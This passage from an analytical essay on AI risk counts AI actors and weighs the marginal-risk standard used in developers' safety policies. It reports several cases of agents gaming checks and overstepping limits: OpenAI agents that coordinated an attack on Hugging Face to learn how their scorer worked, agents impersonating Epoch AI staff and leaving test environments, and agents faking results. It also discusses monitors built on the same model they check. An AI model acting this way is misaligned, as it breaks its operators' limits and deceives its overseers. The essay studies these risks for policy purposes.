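| Each agent exchanging messages | about 1,200 | 580 years |
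| Each agent launched | 20,000 or more | 35 years or less |
| Each agent in a future population | 100 million | two and a half days |

*Own arithmetic. It supposes, contrary to fact, that each unit could end civilisation.*

The last row is absurd because it chooses P before choosing the unit. Counting a company's systems as 700 agents doesn't make them 700 times as dangerous. If the systems together have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in a year, each agent has about a 700th of that chance. The hazard rate is the same under any count, provided that P is adjusted to match. But the choice of unit changes the meaning of "one more actor", which could be another firm entering the industry or another copy of a system being started.

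More copies can still add danger, because they can do more work. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Agents that can succeed only together count as one actor, like the forty technicians who needed one another to release a plague. But the technicians presumably know that they are a group, whereas nobody at OpenAI had assembled these agents into one.

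Copies of a model also differ from colleagues in that they share everything they learned in training. The essay *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, an aspen grove that looks like separate trees but grows from a single root system. All the trunks have the same genes, but someone could plant a cutting far away or graft a genetically different branch onto a trunk. Whether the cutting or the branch belongs to Pando depends on why one asks. Similarly, copies of a model share its flaws even if they are unconnected, and copies of different models share their plans if they are connected.

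Lawyers have faced the same difficulty in deciding whom to hold liable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that what looks like one agent is often many running copies, drawing on several models. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) proposes a type of company that humans would own and AIs would run. The company would hold the agents' resources, so courts would not need to count AIs. An agent needs computing power to pursue any goal, so a court could act against it by seizing that power. This fits Sotos's scheme fairly well, in which a machine with no means of acting is not a threat. The proposal works less well for agents that use somebody else's resources, as agents did in July.

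The best unit for counting AI actors probably depends on the kind of failure, and a single N for "AI" mixes several units together. For a flaw acquired in training, it makes sense to count models, or even training methods. For deliberate misuse, it makes sense to count users, because two people with the same model can want very different things. Companies are the natural unit for decisions about how fast to build and how carefully to test.

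### Seven hundred agents and one attack

The July agents were not independent. 533 of them had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of these quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds stopped what they were doing to follow.

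The agents weren't following a plan from outside either. Their task was to find weaknesses in specified software, but OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Those agents tried to fool the automated scorer instead. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

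The agents did develop some organisation. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents who received them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Others agreed to experiments that risked failing their own tasks, so that the group could learn something. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that David Rein of METR, who was not one of the investigators, called the result a "complex mini-society of AIs". The agents also sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

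Most of the agents individually added almost no risk, because 699 would have done much the same as 700. The agent that opened the message board changed what all the others did, but if it had never run, another would probably have taken its place. Agents had opened another board about five hours earlier. OpenAI's staff had also found and cleared an earlier one after an outage, according to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026), and agents then found another way to communicate.

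The ten developers with a common flaw were in the same position. The useful things to change were those all the agents shared: the impossible tasks, the infrastructure and the model itself. In a shorter account with the same title as the METR report, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the main model involved was an internal one, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

It isn't clear how much of the agents' uniformity came from communicating and how much from being copies. Agents with the same training might have made the same choice in the same position without any contact. The agents on the board were also not a random sample, because those with impossible tasks had more reason to look for help. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some agents the same information but no contact with the others. The investigators could not run one on the main model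 because OpenAI did not make it available to them.

### Similar failures at different firms

Several AI developers have lost control of their agents, which suggests that the cause is not just carelessness at OpenAI. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counted five cases between July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left their test environments and reached real organisations. The Indian Express adds Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to the companies that reported similar incidents.

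Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A misconfigured test can leave a model with access that its testers believe they have removed, whereas OpenAI's agents got past restrictions that did exist. A breach caused by misconfiguration reflects more on the people who set up the test, while one that involves bypassing restrictions reflects more on the model.

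Tests of a Google model more closely resemble what happened in July. In October the firm Trajectory Labs tested agents that it identified as running Gemini 4 Argon. It asked them to retrieve the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them not to give up. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the relevant benchmark. In three hours they sent it 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some under the names of real employees. After the testers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and got back to the original. Agents in these tests also set up their own message board.

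Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) states that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch did not independently verify which model they were running. The incident resembles July's partly by design, since Trajectory Labs wanted to see what agents would do with an impossible task, whereas OpenAI had set its impossible tasks by accident. Still, in both cases the agents, said to come from two rival companies, responded by organising and by looking for the answers in somebody else's systems.

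There are at least three possible shared causes. Developers train agents in broadly similar ways, rewarding them for completing tasks, which may teach them to persist when a person would stop and ask. They also test agents in similar conditions, often by asking them to break into something. And a testing firm that works for several developers can use the same faulty set-up for each of them. These causes need very different remedies. A better test environment would fix the faulty set-up, but if the cause is the training, the same behaviour could appear in products that customers use every day.

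Some evidence suggests that the cause lies in the models. According to Cross, the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8 per cent, with a margin of error from about 4 to 14 per cent if the runs were independent, though the July attack gives some reason to doubt that they were. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

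The close timing of the disclosures is weaker evidence of a common cause than it looks. Several firms disclosed incidents within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's dated back to April. One public failure prompts other firms to search their records, so the disclosures would have appeared around the same time even if the failures had separate causes.

Totals are no easier to interpret, because nobody has agreed on what counts as one incident:

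- METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.
- California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.
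- Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

OpenAI said the lawsuit concerned "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). As a defendant, OpenAI has an interest in spreading the blame. But if the statement is true, the labs' failures are less likely to be independent.

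A shared model can also weaken the checks on it, because a safeguard that runs on the model it guards against may fail at the same time as the model. The METR investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. Mother Jones quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if it had lied, though they saw no sign that it did.

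Some agents cannot be clearly traced to any actor. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts and much aggressive probing, but no case of an agent reaching non-public information. Volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* described one set of automated newspaper searches whose model and operator were unknown. An authority that wanted to reduce N would first have to find out whose agents these were.

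### How many developers, and how far behind the others are

The number of frontier AI developers depends on how "frontier" is defined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong on any list, and a looser definition would add Meta and xAI. Models from at least four Chinese developers (Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai) also appear in reports of agents misbehaving or trying to get round restrictions. The list of nine includes only developers whose models people have watched closely enough to report on, so it may leave out others.

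In Sotos's model, if nine AI developers each had a one-in-a-million chance per year (P) of ending civilisation and nobody else could end it, a tenth would shorten civilisation's median lifetime by about 7,700 years. The tenth developer's effect would be trivial if 3,000 biologists could also end civilisation. Which comparison is right depends on whether biologists could cause the outcome in question.

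The number of actors with dangerous AI capabilities is unlikely to stay small, because capabilities spread. Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. A company that restricts access to a dangerous capability may therefore delay its spread by only a few months, unless developers of open models also restrict it.

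Releasing a model's weights adds actors that selling access to it does not. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. Customers who cannot get past these safeguards do not count towards N. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can run the model unobserved and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

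Suppose that a future model could give its users everything needed to end civilisation, that 10,000 organisations use it, and that each has a P of one in a million without safeguards. In the usual world of 3,000 biologists, releasing the weights would cut the median lifetime from 231 years to about 53. If the developer instead kept the model closed, with safeguards that stopped 99 in every 100 catastrophes its customers would otherwise cause, the median would fall only to about 224 years, including the developer's own P. Counting companies would miss the effect of the release, because it is a single company's decision.

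No such model is known to exist, and the laboratory trial with beginners showed that a chatbot is far from supplying the whole capability. Hardware also limits how many people can run a large model, though this may not last long. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents if they run on cheap models.

The people who obtain an open model would have different motives, but a hidden flaw in the model could affect every copy. A widely used open model may therefore carry both many separate chances of misuse and one large chance of an accident from a shared flaw.

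### One unsafe system in a hundred

In a 2020 online discussion titled *AGI in a vulnerable world*, one suggestion was that if each actor able to build an unsafe AI system has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, about 100 actors would be able to build one before any did. That would leave a long period in which many actors could cause a disaster but none had, giving time to find a solution.

The figure of 100 is an average. If the chances are independent, there is about a 9 per cent chance that at least one of the first nine actors builds an unsafe system. That chance passes one half at the 69th actor and reaches 63 per cent at the 100th.

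The risk again depends on whether the 1 per cent applies to each company or to each new system. If it applies separately to each system, nine companies that build ten systems each would together have about a 60 per cent chance of producing at least one unsafe system. But if the 1 per cent entirely reflects doubt about whether a method they all share is safe, extra companies do not add to the risk.

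Given how developers behave now, 1 per cent is clearly too low for mere loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have all reported incidents in which their agents broke into systems or left their test environments. At 1 per cent per developer, it would take about 400 developers to expect four such firms, but these four are among only nine.

These failures did little lasting damage, so they do not show that the chance of building a catastrophic system is above 1 per cent. But a system has to be both out of control and extremely capable to end civilisation, and in 2026 agents repeatedly got out of control. This suggests that the limits of the agents' abilities, rather than developers' care, were mainly what prevented a catastrophe, and developers are trying to remove those limits. For the 1 per cent figure to hold later, developers would have to become more careful at least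 as fast as their systems become more dangerous.

A survivable accident that frightens everyone could bring this about. One of the METR investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. In response, OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its monitoring, Mother Jones reports. In November the company also opened its internal systems to four outside research groups, according to Inc. Russia (2026). However, it can withhold material, and one group may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance.

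Other events are less encouraging. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training. The company's systems detected the escape within minutes, but the run reportedly continued for two more hours before staff stepped in. Three months after the Hugging Face attack, safety researchers began the October tests on Epoch's website without Epoch's consent.

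Even if 1 per cent is right for today's developers, the hundredth capable actor might arrive soon after the ninth. Once someone releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model, everyone who can retrain it may be able to make it unsafe. If 10,000 groups could do that, the chance that at least one does would stay below one half only if each group's chance were less than about one in 14,000, far below 1 per cent.

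## Whether a small marginal contribution is a reason to proceed

Suppose a developer could show that its next AI system would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, because its rivals have already built systems just as dangerous. To justify going ahead on that basis, the developer also needs the moral premise that an actor is responsible only for the difference it makes while everyone else carries on as before. This premise is built into the marginal-risk standard, under which an AI system is judged by the risk it adds to what other available systems already pose.

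### From open models to a general test

The standard became prominent in AI policy through a debate about whether developers should publish their models' weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defined the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The comparison guards against blaming a model for harmful information that a search engine would have supplied anyway.

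*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, examines existing defences, presents evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The 2024 paper surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several of them. Weak evidence of a risk doesn't show that the risk is small, and the paper called for more research.

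By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness.

The comparison makes sense for misuse because one model can substitute for another. Suppose an open model would give 300 people the means to end civilisation, but 290 of them can already get the same help from a closed model with weak safeguards. Releasing the open model then raises N by 10. Doctors reason similarly when they compare a new drug with the existing treatment, since the patient will take one instead of the other.

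A second developer's system usually runs alongside the first instead of replacing it, and each can fail in its own way, so the second adds to the risk of accidents and loss of control. The danger from the first system is therefore no reason to accept the second, just as one chemical plant's poor safety record is no reason to approve another.

Even for misuse, a comparison made on the day of release can go out of date. Nobody can recall the copies of an open model. If the developer of the closed model repairs its safeguards a year later, the 290 people lose that model's help but can still use the open one. The open model then accounts for 300 actors instead of 10, although nobody has changed it. Users can also retrain an open model in ways that weaken its protections. For such reasons, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends explicit triggers for repeating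 the comparison. It also reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with the alternatives, more than two years after the six steps appeared.

The investment firm a16z argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. Under this test, missing evidence counts against a new law, whereas it would count against a release if developers had to prove their case first.

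### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

Developers also apply the standard to their own closed models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. High and Critical are the framework's two levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism within a day of the framework's publication.

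Two developers who both keep to the last condition can't weaken each other's safeguards, because neither may be laxer than the other. But a third developer that ignores it can lower the standard both must meet. If the third stops one harmful request in ten, a developer that stops two in ten is more protective. Any stricter limit then depends on the condition about overall risk. To apply that condition, OpenAI would have to estimate how many of the people who would misuse its model could not, or would not, have used the rival's.

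OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. For example, a model has High biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic similarly measures one of its biological weapons thresholds against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release of a similar model therefore doesn't lower a model's classification. The release matters later, when the company decides how much protection is enough. At that stage, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' deployments, even if nobody invokes the clause on marginal risk.

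OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It could relax those voluntary practices most freely.

Anthropic has changed its position. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This commitment did not depend on other developers doing the same, though Anthropic had reserved the right to revise key commitments if they did not make similar ones. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following those recommendations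 unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

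The new policy lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to an already high industry-wide risk. If it does, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If Anthropic relies heavily on this argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

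In a footnote, Anthropic defines this kind of argument as one that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes a great deal, since Anthropic's rivals could say the same about the risks from Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic makes two promises to delay development if necessary. The first applies if it is clearly ahead, and lasts only while it believes its lead is significant. The second applies if every competitor at the frontier can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

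This gap may already have practical consequences. Both promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress through automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold by itself.

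The promise about being ahead applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That seems unlikely, since Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy may change again, since UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

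### The case for continuing

If three developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 87.5 per cent. If one of them stops, the risk falls only to 75 per cent, and that developer loses its revenue and most of its influence. If its customers and staff move to a less careful rival, the risk may fall by less than 12.5 points or even rise. A rule that took no account of rivals would require the developer to stop however little that reduced the risk.

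*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and claims that a careful developer can make the total risk lower than it would be without that developer. In this view, Anthropic's marginal risk is negative. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match them. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

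A newcomer that is more careful than existing developers can still raise the total risk. Suppose two developers each carry a 50 per cent risk, and a third joins with a risk of 20 per cent. If the others don't change, the total rises from 75 to 80 per cent. The newcomer lowers the total only if its example brings each of the others below about 44 per cent. At 40 per cent each, the total would be about 71 per cent. If competition from the newcomer instead pushes each of them up to 55 per cent, the total becomes about 84 per cent.

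Amodei acknowledges that a company has the most influence over others when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the argument for trying to lead.

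Anthropic's record supports either side. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi recounts an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the company's $500 billion in computing deals, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and its abandonment of its unilateral commitments. Amodei answered with choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological requests aggressively and not selling to companies based in China. Neither list can show whether total risk is lower, because that depends on what rivals would have done if Anthropic had never existed. The story about recruits is evidence that rivals notice Anthropic's practices, though they might copy the ones that impress applicants rather than those that reduce risk most.

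### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

If a laboratory with poor security has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a pandemic, hardly anyone would say its conduct becomes acceptable when it learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Critics of the marginal-risk standard ask why AI developers should be able to use an excuse that people reject in other dangerous fields.

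With the other laboratory operating, the laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points of risk a month, compared with 1 if it were the only one. Its contribution would be negligible only if other laboratories made a pandemic nearly certain without it, and the obvious response to that would be to close them all.

The critics also doubt that one AI developer's contribution is small. There are between three and ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts. If they share the risk equally, each is responsible for between a tenth and a third of it. If the total extinction risk were 20 per cent, each developer's share would be about 2 to 7 percentage points, which is far more than most people would accept.

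One reply is that simple division overstates the risk each developer adds. In the earlier example where the first powerful system settles the outcome, the third developer added less than 3 percentage points to a risk that was already 86.4 per cent. Proponents of the objection concede that two systems might each be enough to kill everyone, in which case the second failure adds nothing, and that developers using similar technology may fail together. Both considerations lower a developer's marginal risk, while the extra competition that developer creates raises it. Simple division is most accurate when the risks are small and independent.

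A rule that limits marginal risk may also permit a series of steps that it would forbid as a single step. If ten firms each add a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every month, together they add nearly 10 per cent a month and about 70 per cent over a year. Yet each firm can truthfully report that its latest release added about 1 per cent or less. A firm that may not add 5 percentage points at once can add 1 point five times, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

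A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, prevents this if a company uses it for the whole decision, but not if the company measures capability against 2021 and chooses its safeguards by looking at its rivals' current products. A yearly limit on the risk each firm adds would stop a firm from dividing one large step into small ones, but it would still let ten firms add ten times as much risk as one. Only a limit on the total risk the industry adds would deal with both problems.

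The critics still object that the standard discourages cooperation. If each developer treats the others' behaviour as fixed, none of them considers an agreement that would make everyone safer. Anthropic's requirement to report its advocacy partly addresses this objection, because the company must show that it has tried to change the situation it uses as a justification.

Another reply to this criticism is that the people building advanced AI aren't relying on the idea that they add only a little risk. They believe they are improving the odds of a good future. The critics answer that they object to making marginal risk an official part of AI policy, whatever the developers' motives. The critics have a point, because a careless developer can use the same rule without improving the odds.

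### Dividing 87.5 per cent among three developers

Marginal contributions also leave out much of the total risk in the example of three developers with independent 50 per cent risks. Each developer adds 12.5 percentage points to the risk from the other two. These contributions sum to 37.5 points, but the total risk is 87.5 per cent, so 50 points are not part of any developer's marginal contribution.

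The missing points come from cases in which two or three systems fail. Any one of those failures would have ended civilisation by itself, so each developer could truthfully say that its restraint would have changed nothing.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides all the points among the developers. Suppose they arrive one at a time. The first adds 50 points, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Averaging over every possible order of arrival gives each developer about 29.2 points, and the three shares add up to 87.5.

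We can also reach the same figure by dividing the probability of each possible catastrophe equally among the developers whose systems fail. A developer then gets all 12.5 points for the cases in which only its system fails, half of the 25 points for those in which one other system also fails, and a third of the 12.5 points for those in which all three fail.

| Each developer's own risk | Total risk | Added by each, given the other two | Points left unassigned | Shapley value for each |
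|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 | 50 | 29.2 |

*Own arithmetic for three developers who fail independently. The last three columns are in percentage points.*

When each developer's risk is 1 per cent, the choice of method makes almost no difference. At 50 per cent, only a quarter of a developer's own risk counts under the marginal method. The marginal-risk standard therefore discounts risk most when every developer is extremely dangerous, which is when a discount is hardest to defend.

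Marginal risk and Shapley value can also differ greatly when developers share a flaw. In the earlier example of ten developers who all relied on one method, each had a marginal risk of zero but a Shapley value of 1 point.

However, the Shapley value doesn't predict how much the total risk would fall if one developer stopped. A developer with a share of 29.2 points can lower the total by only 12.5 points by stopping while the others continue. The calculation also gives every order of arrival equal weight, even when the actual order is known. It is more useful for dividing costs, such as contributions to a safety research fund, than for deciding whether to close a company.

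### Acts that harm only together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. He imagined that two people, X and Y, shoot a third person at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot made him worse off, because he would have died from the other anyway. If only the separate effects of each act mattered, neither X nor Y would have harmed him, a conclusion Parfit thought plainly mistaken.

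He needed a way to avoid blaming people who merely happened to be nearby, so he defined the group that does the harm as the smallest group of people who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If two of the three AI systems fail, their two developers form that group. The third developer took a terrible risk but did not cause this catastrophe.

Parfit did not think that people should always act according to their share of a joint result. In another of his examples, a hundred miners are trapped underground, and raising the lift takes the weight of four people. Three are ready, and a fourth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people on his own. If he goes elsewhere, somebody else will take his place at the lift. Someone who counted a quarter of the miners as his own achievement would join the three, because 25 is more than ten, and the ten others would die unnecessarily.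 He would make the same mistake if he used the Shapley value, which credits each of the five possible rescuers with 20 miners.

The miners example supports part of the case for a careful AI developer. In deciding what to do, a company should give a lot of weight to what its decision would change, and knowing its share of the blame is no substitute. The example of the two gunmen shows that making no difference does not always excuse an act. A company can accept both conclusions by asking what its decision would change and also whether it is taking part in something that no one should be doing.

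Those who judge each actor by the difference it makes can reply that the fault lies in the developers' failure to agree. A company does not control its rivals, and blaming it for a catastrophe it could not have prevented protects nobody. But every other developer can make the same argument, and by that reasoning no developer would be at fault for the result if two or three systems failed.

A rule based purely on the difference an actor makes could still forbid a developer to proceed, though. No developer knows in advance whether its rivals' systems will fail. If its own system is going to fail, there is a one-in-four chance that both of the others will work, in which case stopping would save everyone. Its marginal risk of 12.5 percentage points looks small beside the 75 per cent risk that the others create, but in a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it amounts to a billion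 expected deaths.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

If the three developers stop one after another, each lowers the risk by more than the one before, as when actors are removed from Sotos's model. The first lowers it by 12.5 percentage points, the second by 25 and the third by 50. Whether they can stop together depends on how much they would lose by stopping.

Suppose each of three developers thinks stopping is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 20 points. While both rivals continue, stopping would lower the risk by only 12.5 points, so each developer continues. If one stopped, stopping would become worthwhile for a second, and then for the third. All three might carry on indefinitely, although a single company that stopped against its own calculation could persuade the others to follow. A marginal analysis that took the rivals' behaviour as fixed would include only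 the 12.5 points from that company's decision, although the decision would remove the entire risk once the others followed.

If the required reduction is 30 points, one company stopping is not enough to make the others stop. Each would still stop if it were sure that both others would, so they need an agreement and a way to check that everyone is keeping it. If the required reduction is 60 points, all three would prefer that everyone stop, but each would be tempted to restart once the other two had stopped, so the agreement would also need enforcement. The last developer left in the market could also earn much more than before, which would increase the temptation.

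Amodei's 2026 proposals are an attempt at joint restraint, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In September he called for outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. In November he outlined principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors.

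Anthropic has taken some steps alone. Freedom Bunker reports that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. The company also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the period.

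A company that waited 90 days rather than 14 could lose most of a lead of a few months if it acted alone. If all its rivals had to wait as well, their relative positions would not change, which is the argument for acting together. Work with older models would continue in the meantime, so the real delay would be shorter than the waiting period.

A law that bound only American companies would not slow Chinese ones. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If each waiting period delayed the Americans by a full 90 days, two to four periods would use up that lead. The plan therefore depends on coordination with China, or on export controls slowing Chinese developers by a similar amount.

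Opponents of the plan worry about who would control the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour and shut out newcomers. Limiting the number of developers does protect existing ones from competition, whether or not it improves safety. An independent regulator and rules that apply only to the most capable systems might reduce this problem but wouldn't remove it.

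Competitors have not obviously slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei's first call for pacing. OpenAI has proposed a way to measure the pace. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, it published how the perplexity of its models has improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If every developer published comparable figures, each could see whether the others were slowing their initial training. But a company could still make its models more capable through later training or better tools, which might hardly change the figure.
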